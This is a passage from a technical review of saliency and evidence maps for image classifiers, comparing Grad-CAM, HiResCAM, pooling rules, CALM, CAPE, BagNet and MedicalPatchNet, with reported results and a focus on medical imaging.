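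They then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part. They made one set by joining pairs of ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. For each heat map, they divided the magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) of its values in the blind part by the magnitude of the whole map. On their scale of 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a uniform map would score about 49.

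| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM also fails, even though it does not use gradients. The failing methods all apply a single weight to each channel across the whole image, however they compute that weight. EigenCAM does no better than a uniform map.

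Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler, untrained network with one linear layer that cannot use the lower half of the image. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not blank, including the unused half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, with random weights, the sum behind each cell is negative as often as positive, and Grad-CAM's last step sets the negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The bound on the expected value is still informative because it depends on how bright the image is at that place and not on whether the network can use it.

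An ordinary VGG has no such blind spot, so the experiment shows that the error can happen but not how large it usually is. Draelos and Carin provide some evidence of its size in networks without a mask. They trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that feed the flattened feature map into one dense layer, so the true contribution of each cell is known. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true one ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because its formula defines the true contribution for these networks.

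The error is hard to spot by eye. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the named object. So a reviewer who chose the method with the more convincing maps would tend to choose the less accurate one.

### Which errors the evidence map removes

HiResCAM's proof covers heads with one dense layer. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a guarantee for heads with several. The ReLU is again the reason. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU($a+b-3$), where $a$ and $b$ come from two different cells and both equal 2, so the output is 1. HiResCAM credits each cell with 2, because the gradient for each is 1. Yet setting either cell to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. The cells act jointly, so no division of the score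 between them fully describes their effect. HiResCAM scored zero in the masked VGG because cells with no outgoing weights have no gradient. This shows that it gives no credit to disconnected cells, but not that it divides the credit correctly among the visible ones.

An evidence map removes both problems by changing the network. If the class logit is the mean of $N$ cells, raising any cell by 1 raises the logit by exactly $1/N$, so no cell can have a high score without contributing to the logit. There are also no joint effects, because the head combines cells only by adding them. This holds whether the head has one 1×1 layer or several.

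Errors that arise in the backbone remain. In the masked VGG, HiResCAM's map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no effect on the network's output. The map was right about the cells, but the visible cells depended on pixels well below the tiles they covered on screen. An evidence map drawn over the image in the same way has the same fault. A blank area does not prove that the pixels there had no effect, and a bright area may get its score from pixels nearby.

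The new map also explains only the new network. If a hospital wants to know why its validated VGG-16 flagged certain scans last year, it can't find out from the maps of a retrained network with an evidence layer, because that network may reach the same diagnoses for different reasons. For the old network, HiResCAM is a better choice than Grad-CAM, though its values are not exact shares of the score.

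## Turning the map into class scores

The conversions described so far average each class's evidence map into a logit and pass the logits to softmax. A builder who copies a trained network's weights has to keep both steps, because the network's predictions depend on them, but one who retrains can replace either. The pooling rule determines how much a single cell of the map can affect the logit, and softmax affects whether one class's map can be interpreted without the others.

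### Four pooling rules

Let $A_c(i)$ be the score of cell $i$ for class $c$ on a map with $N$ cells. The table applies four rules to two 16×16 maps. In one map, a single cell holds 10 and the rest hold zero, as a tiny lesion might produce. In the other, every cell holds 0.5, as a disease spread over the whole image might produce. The third column gives the derivative of the class score with respect to $A_c(i)$.

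| Rule | Class score | Influence of cell $i$ | One cell at 10 | All cells at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_c(i)$ | $1/N$ | 0.039 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_i A_c(i)$ | 1 for the highest cell, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Top-k, with $k=10$ | Mean of the $k$ highest cells | $1/k$ for those cells, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp, with $r=1$ | $\frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{rA_c(i)}\right)$ | $e^{rA_c(i)}/\sum_j e^{rA_c(j)}$ | 4.47 | 0.5 |

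Averaging ranks the diffuse map far above the lesion map, and the other three rules reverse that order. A network trained with averaging can still detect a one-cell lesion, but it needs to give that cell a score in the hundreds, since raising the logit by 2 requires a score of 512. Noise makes detection harder. If every cell carried independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is more than the 0.039 the lesion adds. The highest of 256 such noise values would typically be about 2.8, well below the lesion's score of 10.

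Averaging therefore suits diseases that change large areas. It is also the only one of the four rules that preserves a converted ResNet's logits, and the only one that makes every cell an exact share of the score.

The maximum suits tasks where one lesion is enough for a diagnosis, but its map is easy to misread. If two lesions score 10 and 9.9, they look equally bright, yet the weaker one has no effect on the decision, and hiding the stronger one lowers the score by only 0.1. Training is also slow. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), which compares pooling rules for tiny objects in large images, notes that the whole training signal passes through the position of the maximum. Pinheiro and Collobert (2014), in *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks*, note that all cells may start with the same wrong score, and each step corrects only one. Top-k spreads the signal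 over more cells, but the builder has to guess how many cells a lesion fills. If $k=10$ and the lesion fills one cell, the other nine cells are background.

Log-sum-exp gives a score between the mean and the maximum. *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a large value of the parameter $r$ brings the score close to the maximum and a small one brings it close to the mean. For the lesion map, the score is 0.07 with $r=0.1$ and 8.9 with $r=5$. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) makes $r$ a learned parameter but keeps it above a fixed minimum, so that training cannot reduce log-sum-exp to averaging.

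Pinheiro and Collobert tested three of the rules by training on ImageNet photographs with only image-level labels, then using the maps to label individual pixels in another collection, Pascal VOC. On the 2008 edition, the average per-class accuracy was 44.3% with the maximum, 47.5% with a plain sum and 56.3% with log-sum-exp at $r=5$. This is good evidence that log-sum-exp helps a map cover an everyday object, but weaker evidence about small lesions, and the test did not measure diagnostic accuracy.

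With $r=1$, log-sum-exp followed by softmax becomes a single softmax over all cells and classes:

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_i e^{A_c(i)}}{\sum_{c'}\sum_j e^{A_{c'}(j)}}$$

*LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) compares the rule to merging fine labels into coarse ones, which adds the exponentials of the fine labels' logits. Here the fine labels are "disease at cell 1", "disease at cell 2" and so on, so each cell has an exact share of the class probability. In the 2×2 example from the single-layer conversion, the disease map is 2.5, 5.5, −1.5, −0.5 and the healthy map is −1, −2, 2, 1. Averaging gave a disease probability of 0.82, while this rule gives 0.96, of which the top-right cell supplies 0.91.

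### What softmax leaves undetermined

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The earlier discussion of the bias showed two weight changes that altered the maps but not the probabilities. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove the general result that, when class scores are sums over cells, adding any single map to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same holds for averages, because every logit then rises by the mean of the added map.

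In the 2×2 example, this freedom is enough to blank out either map completely:

| Change to both maps | Disease map | Healthy map | Disease minus healthy | Disease probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, 5.5, −1.5, −0.5 | −1, −2, 2, 1 | 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5 | 0.82 |
| Subtract the disease map | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3.5, −7.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5 | 0.82 |
| Subtract the healthy map | 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5 | 0.82 |

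Only the difference between the maps stays fixed. A user who saw the disease map alone could conclude from the second row that the network had found nothing, and from the third that it had found strong evidence.

With a single linear layer, the shift comes from adding the same 2,048 weights (and perhaps a constant) to every class. Those weights apply to all images, so the network cannot choose a new shift for each one, but the shift can still distort the evidence. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed two linear heads that make identical predictions for every image. They then arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on its own photograph. The share was 65.7% for one head and 11.9% for the other. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes the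 class score back through the network, but the shift would affect an evidence map in the same way.

Someone could also exploit this freedom deliberately. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that the activations in one corner of the feature map feed into every class's score. The alteration changed the Grad-CAM heat maps computed from the logits but not the network's probabilities. An assessor who checks only single-class maps and predictions could miss such a change, but it cancels out of the difference between two classes.

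### When to display the difference

With two classes and average pooling, the difference between the two class maps is the right map to display. The builder can make it the network's only map without changing accuracy, because softmax over two logits gives the same probabilities as a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, applied to their difference $s$. In the example, subtracting the healthy weights from the disease weights gives a single layer with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, which outputs 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5. Setpal and Liu note that a model with one output and a sigmoid does not have the ambiguity.

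With more classes, the display needs a class to compare against. The probability of class $k$ depends on its logit's lead over every other class:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} e^{-(s_k - s_{k'})}}$$

Each lead $s_k - s_{k'}$ is the mean of one difference map. A model with five disease grades has ten pairs of grades, too many to show at once. The most useful pairs to show are probably the predicted grade and the runner-up and, if a doctor disagrees with the model, the predicted grade and the doctor's.

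Setpal and Liu also summarise the evidence by subtracting the average of all classes' maps from each class's map. This gives one map per class and removes the ambiguity, but opposing evidence can cancel. A cell that favours grade 3 over grade 0 and grade 4 over grade 3 may be near zero on the grade 3 map, although it matters to both comparisons.

Difference maps do not work as well with the other pooling rules. Suppose a two-cell image has the maps 5, 0 for class A and 0, 4 for class B, and the model scores each class by its maximum. Class A wins by 5 to 4. Adding 10 to the second cell of both maps leaves the difference map at 5, −4, but now class B wins by 14 to 10. With maximum, top-k and log-sum-exp pooling, adding the same constant to every cell of every map does not change the prediction, but adding a map that varies from cell to cell can. The individual maps are therefore less arbitrary,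 and a builder who uses these rules should display both. Penalizing the size of the maps during training can also resolve the ambiguity.

### A separate sigmoid for each class

A builder can also apply a sigmoid to each class's logit separately, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. A logit of zero then always means 50%, and adding 2 to every logit changes every probability, so training has to determine the level of each logit. This design suits images that may show several diseases at once. It is awkward for disease grades, because the probabilities don't have to add up to one and the model may give two grades 70% each.

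Gairola and colleagues trained linear heads with softmax and with sigmoids on the same frozen backbones. With layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50, switching from softmax to sigmoids raised the grid score from 52% to 92% for a backbone pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels, and from 19% to 51% for one pretrained with CLIP, which uses images paired with text. Accuracy changed little. For three vision transformers, a different type of network, the change ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points.

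However, Grad-CAM, the tested method closest to an evidence map from a single linear layer, did not improve consistently on ordinary networks. Sigmoids give the class score a meaningful zero, but they may not make the maps better localised.

### CALM

Kim and colleagues moved softmax before the pooling. They judged CAM by three requirements that earlier researchers had proposed for any attribution map and found that it fails all three. An evidence map averaged before softmax avoids some of these failures.

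*Implementation invariance* requires two models that compute the same function to have the same map. A single-class evidence map fails this requirement because of the constant-shift objection described earlier. Kim and colleagues accept that rescaling each map between its lowest and highest cell removes a constant shift. Rescaling does not remove a shift that varies from cell to cell, but using the difference map does.

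*Sensitivity* requires a cell's value to be non-zero if changing the cell changes the output, and zero if it does not. CAM's display violates this by setting negative cells to zero even though they lowered the score. Raw evidence maps mostly satisfy it. Under averaging, replacing a cell with zero changes the logit by the cell's value divided by $N$, so only a cell that is already zero can be removed without effect. Evidence maps still violate sensitivity if the display hides negative values, or under maximum pooling, where the lesion scoring 9.9 has a large value but no influence on the output.

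*Completeness* requires the values to add up to the model's output, which Kim and colleagues take to be the class probability. An evidence map accounts for the logit instead. For two classes, the mean of the difference map is the logarithm of the odds, here log(0.82/0.18) = 1.5. This account is complete, but few users can interpret log-odds, and a cell's value cannot be read as "12 percentage points of the diagnosis".

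CALM, short for class activation latent mapping, assumes that the cue for recognising an image lies in one cell, $z$, whose position is unknown. A 1×1 convolution followed by softmax at each cell gives $p(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of class $y$ for image $x$ if the cue is in that cell. Another 1×1 convolution, with one output per cell, gives $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the cue is there. The model makes these outputs non-negative and scales them to add up to one. It then multiplies the two and adds over the cells:

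$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

Each product is one cell of the displayed map, so the cells add up to the class probability.

In the 2×2 example, softmax at each cell gives disease probabilities of 0.971, 0.999, 0.029 and 0.182. If the location weights are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the disease map is 0.194, 0.600, 0.003 and 0.018, and the probability is 0.815. With equal weights, the probability would be only 0.55, compared with 0.82 when pooling comes first. Softmax limits each cell's value to between zero and one, so the strong evidence in the top-right cell can no longer outweigh the two cells against disease unless that cell has a larger location weight.

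Kim and colleagues trained CALM in two ways. The first maximises the probability of the correct class, summed over all cells. The second, expectation-maximisation, calculates the share of that probability each cell currently contributes, then trains the cells towards those shares as fixed targets.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 70.6% with direct training and 70.4% with expectation-maximisation. On OpenImages, a set of everyday objects, it fell from 72.1% to 70.9% and 70.1%, respectively. On photographs of 200 bird species, direct training lowered it from 70.6% to 59.6%, while expectation-maximisation raised it to 71.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to the simpler last layer, which requires the backbone to do more of the processing.

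One test of the maps used 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts. It measured how well the difference between the two species' maps matched those parts. The average precision was 34.3% for CALM with expectation-maximisation, 29.6% for CAM and 27.3% for CALM with direct training. The probabilistic design does not guarantee a better map, and the training method matters at least as much.

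CALM solves the softmax problem and satisfies completeness, but the claim that it is implementation invariant is too strong. The cells must add up to the class probability, but two networks that give the same probabilities for every image could divide them differently among the cells. The values can also be added across classes, which is a more practical advantage. For a model with five retinopathy grades, adding the maps for grades 1 to 4 would show where it found any retinopathy.

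### CAPE

Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, also apply softmax at each cell, but need no separate layer for the location weights. They average the maps of all classes into $\bar A(i)$ and apply softmax over the cells of this average:

$$P_c(i) = \frac{e^{A_c(i)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{A_{c'}(i)}}\cdot\frac{e^{\bar A(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\bar A(j)}}$$

The probability of class $c$ is the sum of $P_c(i)$ over the cells. Adding the same map to every class changes how much each cell counts, so training constrains this shared map, which would have no effect in an ordinary classifier. The only new parameter is a temperature, which controls how sharp the probabilities are.

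Maps for different classes can be compared in percentage points. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, CAPE gives "husky" 12.8% and "malamute" 10.9%, and the differences between the two maps add up to the 1.9-point gap. Chowdhury and colleagues also added up the map values by region in images of single white blood cells, which the model classified as normal or as showing a form of leukaemia. In one version of the model, 55.5% of the total probability came from grid positions outside the blood cell. They point out that this region is also the largest, but an assessor would still want to know why it contributes so much.

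Training CAPE with the usual loss alone gave 72.95% accuracy on ImageNet, so Chowdhury and colleagues trained it to imitate an ordinary head. They either fitted it to a finished network or trained the two heads together.

| ResNet-50 accuracy | Leukaemia | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 90.5% | 83.34% | 76.13% |
| CAPE, fitted afterwards | 90.3% | 82.12% | 74.42% |
| CAPE, trained together | 89.8% | 82.19% | 74.64% |

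Accuracy fell only slightly, but average confidence on ImageNet's validation images fell from 79.7% to 46.7% for the version fitted afterwards and to 6.8% for the one trained together. Making the cells add up to a probability is less useful if users can no longer judge from it how far to trust the answer.

CAPE's maps also did worse than CAM's on some common tests. When Chowdhury and colleagues used the map to mask the bird photographs, the average loss of confidence was 22.2% for CAPE fitted afterwards and 21.2% for CAM. They suggest that CAPE leaves out features that similar classes share, such as a dog's torso. Their variant μ-CAPE restores these features and reduces the loss to 15.9%, but it loses the property that motivated CAPE, because its cells no longer add up to the prediction.

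Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the ordinary classifier. They compared an ordinary head with an untrained CAPE head that had the same weights, and report in the CAPE supplement that the two gave the same answer for 90.5% of the leukaemia images, 89.0% of the birds and 87.4% of ImageNet. About one prediction in ten changed because the untrained CAPE head applies softmax before pooling and weights the map's cells unequally instead of taking a plain average.

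### The dual-branch sigmoid head

Oh and Noh add a second head to draw the map. This does not reduce accuracy, because the original softmax head still makes the decision. The new head has the same structure as the original but starts from new weights, and it is the only part they train. Each image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, so the loss gives the positive example more weight, by a factor of 999 for 1,000 classes.

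Oh and Noh report that the extra branch adds 8% to the parameters of a ResNet-50 and 18% to the time per image. In their masking tests, which gave mixed results on birds and cars, the average loss of confidence fell from 48.86% to 3.77% for ResNet-50 on car photographs. They also measured how often the network named the right object on ImageNet and the map also located it well enough. This rose from 47.69% to 49.44% with ResNet-50 but barely changed with VGG-16, from 43.13% to 43.14%.

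The ResNet-50 gain also depended on setting all negative weights to zero before drawing the map. When Oh and Noh kept the negative weights, the result was 39.82%, well below ordinary CAM. They present the sigmoid branch as a way to restore the sign of the evidence, but their best-scoring maps leave out the evidence against the class.

The greater drawback is that the map is less faithful to the decision. Retraining the sigmoid branch could change every map without changing any diagnosis. An assessor cannot check the map by averaging its cells and comparing the result with the decision's logit. After the negative weights are removed, the cells don't even account for the sigmoid branch's own score. The softmax head can also predict a class to which the sigmoid branch assigns a low probability, and the display will still show a map for that class. In CAPE's comparison, two heads that shared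 all their weights still disagreed on about a tenth of images, which suggests that this is a real risk for Oh and Noh's heads, which do not share weights.

Even the masking results are hard to interpret, because Oh and Noh do not specify which head's confidence they measured. If they measured the sigmoid branch's, the test shows that the map matches the branch that produced it, but not that it matches the model's decision.

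A builder who wants to show the sigmoid branch's maps can also use that branch to classify. Gairola and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the new classifier needs its own validation. If the softmax head has to stay, it is safer to show the difference between its own maps, because that difference comes from the same weights as the decision.

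## Choosing the backbone and the size of the region behind each cell

The backbone determines which pixels can affect each cell's score, and the head combines the cells into a class score. Djoumessi and Berens name Soft-CAM's 16×16 maps as a limitation and attribute them to the large receptive fields of ResNet and VGG. But the number of cells and the receptive field are separate properties, and a builder can change one without the other. A coarse grid limits how many locations the map can distinguish. A wide receptive field makes it unclear which pixels produced a cell's high score, even when the grid is fine.

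### Computing the grid and the receptive field

A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output at every second position, halving the grid's height and width. ResNet-50 has five such layers, so its total stride is 2⁵ = 32 and it produces a 16×16 map from a 512×512-pixel image.

The receptive field grows layer by layer. A $k×k$ kernel covers $k$ neighbouring outputs of the previous layer in each direction. If those outputs lie $j$ pixels apart in the image, the layer widens the field by $(k-1)j$ pixels. For layer $l$ with kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, starting from $r_0 = j_0 = 1$:

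$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

For Torchvision's ResNet-50, this gives:

| Layers | Total stride | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 2 | 7 |
| 3×3 max pooling | 4 | 11 |
| First stage, three 3×3 convolutions | 4 | 35 |
| Second stage, four 3×3 convolutions | 8 | 91 |
| Third stage, six 3×3 convolutions | 16 | 267 |
| Fourth stage, three 3×3 convolutions | 32 | 427 |

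*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) gives the same figure of 427×427. The original 2015 design puts the stride in a different layer of each block, which widens the receptive field to 483×483. The evidence layer doesn't change the field because it is a 1×1 convolution, for which $k-1$ is zero.

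VGG-16 has 13 convolutions of 3×3 and five pooling layers of 2×2. Its total stride is also 32, but its receptive field is only 212 pixels wide. Without the last pooling layer, it would produce a 32×32 map from a 512-pixel image, and its receptive field would be 196 pixels wide.

A ResNet-50 can also produce a 32×32 map. Torchvision has an option that removes the last stride and spreads out the kernels of the layers after it. The original 256 cells keep their values and the new cells fall between them, though the logit changes slightly because it is now the mean of 1,024 cells. Each cell's receptive field is still 427 pixels wide, so the finer grid doesn't make any single cell more specific. Enlarging the image to 1,024 pixels instead gives the same grid and halves the share of the image's width that each field covers, but the builder has to retrain the network for the larger scale.

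### What lies beneath a bright cell

The receptive field of a ResNet-50 cell has 178 times the area of the cell's tile on screen. For a cell near the middle of a 512-pixel image, it covers about 70% of the image. A haemorrhage 200 pixels away can therefore raise the score of a cell whose own tile shows healthy retina. Pixels near the middle of the field usually have more influence because more paths lead from them through the network, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

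ResNet-50's padding centres each receptive field on the top-left corner of its tile rather than its middle. A map stretched evenly over the image is therefore about 16 pixels too far down and to the right. VGG-16 does not have this offset.

Most displays enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolation, which turns 256 numbers into 262,144. Each displayed value is a weighted average of nearby cells. If two neighbouring cells hold 10 and 2, the point halfway between them shows 6, although the network never computed a score there. The resulting smooth blob can look like the outline of a lesion, but its shape comes from the interpolation formula.

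### BagNet

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) narrows the receptive field of ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions. BagNet-33 keeps five 3×3 convolutions, which widen the field by 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, from 1 to 33. Leaving out the last one gives BagNet-17, and leaving out the last two gives BagNet-9. The total stride is 8, so the 33×33 patches overlap heavily, and about 60×60 of them fit on a 512-pixel image.

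The head is the usual average and linear layer, so the class score ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Despite this restriction, BagNet-33 put the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. The finer grid slows the network to about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

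When the region behind each cell is small, a builder can cut out the patch behind a high score and know that nothing outside it contributed. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up. They also examined a photograph of a cleaver that the network had labelled "granny smith", and traced the error to the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber in the picture.

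BagNet maps highlight regions that ordinary networks also use. When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 scored highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. Masking the squares chosen by the best of four post-hoc methods, computed on ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.38. For VGG-16, the best post-hoc method lowered the probability slightly more than BagNet-33 did, to 0.16 compared with 0.19. Ordinary networks seem to rely heavily on small local patterns too, which would explain why a small receptive field reduces accuracy so little.

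### Sparse BagNet

In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) moved BagNet-33's linear layer in front of the pooling, as in the single-layer conversion described earlier. The converted network produces the whole map in one pass, whereas the original BagNet needs a separate pass for each patch. They also added a lasso penalty, which pushes most cells towards zero. They tested the model on retinal photographs, first on referable diabetic retinopathy (grades 2 to 4 against grades 0 and 1) and then on all five grades.

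| | Accuracy, referable disease | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Accuracy, five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 0.960 | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| BagNet without the penalty | 93.6% | 0.957 | 77.9% | 86.4% |
| Sparse BagNet | 92.8% | 0.937 | 75.0% | 85.0% |

The five-grade accuracy does not show how badly sparse BagNet classified grades 3 and 4. It got none of the grade 3 images right, labelling 95% of them as grade 2, and got only 22% of the grade 4 images right. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture is not designed for the larger lesions of these grades. That can't be the whole explanation, because the BagNet without the penalty has the same 33-pixel field and correctly classified 52% of grade 3 and 43% of grade 4. The penalty must account for much of the failure, probably together with the rarity of these grades, which make up 3% and 1% of the images.

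A small receptive field does not produce a clean map by itself. On 15 images with marked lesions, only 22% of the patches with positive scores contained a lesion when the network had no sparsity penalty, compared with 79% for Sparse BagNet, which has one.

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained Sparse BagNet to detect retinopathy of any grade. Its accuracy was 90.6%, against 91.4% for ResNet-50, and its area under the curve was 0.904, against 0.935. On ten outside datasets, each model was more accurate on five. The gaps ranged from 8.9 points in favour of Sparse BagNet on a set of only 89 images to 10.4 points against it on a set of 757. The paper calls the two models "comparable", which is fair on average, but Sparse BagNet may be much less accurate than ResNet-50 at a clinic whose images resemble the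 second set.

### Attention between cells

Some signs are hard to interpret without their surroundings, which a 33-pixel patch may not include. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens tried to restore this context by inserting an attention module between the backbone and the evidence layer. Attention replaces each cell's features with a weighted mix of other cells' features, with weights that depend on the image. The module applies attention within windows of the feature map, both at full resolution and on a copy with half as many cells in each direction, and adds the two results. A 1×1 evidence layer then scores the cells as before.

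They tested the design on diabetic retinopathy with five grades and on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, with six.

| Accuracy | Diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 with attention | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-50 with attention and lasso | 84.7% | 78.6% |
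| BagNet-33 with attention and lasso | 85.3% | 77.3% |

The narrow field did not lower performance on retinopathy, but it lowered performance on macular degeneration by 3.7 points. Adding attention recovered more than half of that loss. Part of this gain may come from the larger model, since the attention module increases BagNet-33 from 16 million to 63 million parameters.

On 81 retinal photographs with marked retinopathy lesions, the sparse BagNet version located the lesions considerably more precisely than the ResNet version. For macular degeneration, the maps were compared with a deletion test, which hid the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The sparse ResNet version did better on this test, and the authors suggest that the larger lesions of this disease favour a wider field. The test measures how much the model depends on those patches, so it does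 not show that the ResNet map located the lesions more accurately.

With attention, a cell's score can depend on pixels outside its own patch. For BagNet-33, the best window was ten cells wide. Ten neighbouring cells span 105 pixels, and the half-resolution copy extends this to 185. A lesion at one end of the window can therefore raise the score of a cell at the other end, even if that cell's own patch is healthy. The cell's score is still an exact share of the logit, because the averaging has not changed, but a user can no longer assume that it came only from the cell's 33×33 patch.

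Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens nevertheless describe each position in the map as showing a local contribution. They measured precision with 33×33 patches to match BagNet's receptive field, although attention has widened that field. The high precision suggests that the evidence mostly stayed near the lesions. BagNet's architecture alone guarantees that evidence is local, but a builder who adds attention has to test this on every new dataset.

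### MedicalPatchNet

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) enforces locality by cutting the image up before the network receives it. It divides a 512-pixel chest X-ray into an 8×8 grid of separate 64×64-pixel patches and runs the same backbone, EfficientNetV2-S, on each. It then averages the patch scores for each of 14 labels and applies a sigmoid. No information passes between patches before the averaging, so each tile on screen is exactly the region behind its score. Unlike BagNet's patches, these don't overlap, so a lesion on a boundary is split between patches.

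For the ten labels whose findings radiologists had outlined, the area under the curve was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same backbone on whole images. Over all 14 labels it was 0.902, compared with 0.911, and sensitivity fell from 79.8% to 76.3%. The drop was largest for pneumonia, where the area under the curve was 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, which give a map of only 2×2 cells.

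The gap was wider on everyday photographs, where objects are larger and more varied, than on X-rays. After 30 rounds of training, MedicalPatchNet detected 64.0% of the objects present (its sensitivity), compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Wienholt and colleagues call the gap "slightly larger", which is true for the area under the curve (0.959 against 0.974) but not for sensitivity.

Wienholt and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. The hit rate, which is how often the highest point of the map falls inside the radiologist's outline, was 48.5% for MedicalPatchNet, 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. The second measure divides the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline by their combined area. It averaged 0.069 for MedicalPatchNet's best map and 0.054 for Grad-CAM++, the best of the post-hoc methods. These averages include images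 where the map highlighted an absent finding or missed a real one. When only findings that were present and highlighted were counted, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238 and MedicalPatchNet 0.168. MedicalPatchNet is better at pointing to a finding than at outlining it, as expected with 64-pixel squares.

To smooth the blocky map, Wienholt and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels, run the network again and average the maps. Unlike interpolation, this adds real measurements. Shifts of 8 pixels take 64 passes, and shifts of one pixel take 4,096. However, only the unshifted pass produces the decision, so the cells of the smoothed map no longer average exactly to the logit.

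The scores also depended on the choice of map, so they should be read with caution. One version multiplies all patch scores for a label by the predicted probability. This cannot move the highest point within a single pass, yet the hit rate for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) was 49.8% with the multiplication and 79.4% without it. The difference must come from later processing, such as averaging shifted maps that each have a different probability. An assessor should ask for results on the unsmoothed map.

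The maps exposed a shortcut. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the highest scores lay along a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The post-hoc maps also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

### INSIGHT and FA-CNN

A map can be built into the network without tying each cell to a small region. Zhang, Chen and Kanan (2024), in *INSIGHT*, designed a head for CT scans and for microscope slides of tissue, which can contain billions of pixels. A pretrained vision transformer first processes each CT slice or each tile of a slide. A detection module with small kernels then scores the cells, and a context module with larger kernels suppresses false alarms. With $D$ for the detection map, $C$ for the context map and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid, the fused map is

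$$H = \sigma\big((1-\sigma(C))\,D\big)$$

A larger kernel widens the region behind each cell. With a 5×5 kernel, for example, the 24 surrounding cells also affect a cell's score. The wider region hardly matters in INSIGHT, because the transformer's attention has already mixed information from the whole slice or tile into every cell.

The formula also suppresses cells less than its description suggests. For a cell with a detection score of 4, $H$ is about 0.98 without suppression from the context module. Strong suppression ($C = 3$) lowers it only to 0.55, whereas a cell with a detection score of −4 gets 0.02. Suppression therefore moves a cell toward neutral rather than marking it as healthy. A later step sets all cells below a threshold to zero and computes that threshold from the whole map, so each cell's contribution depends on the others. The last step, SmoothMax, averages the cells,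 giving much more weight to the high ones.

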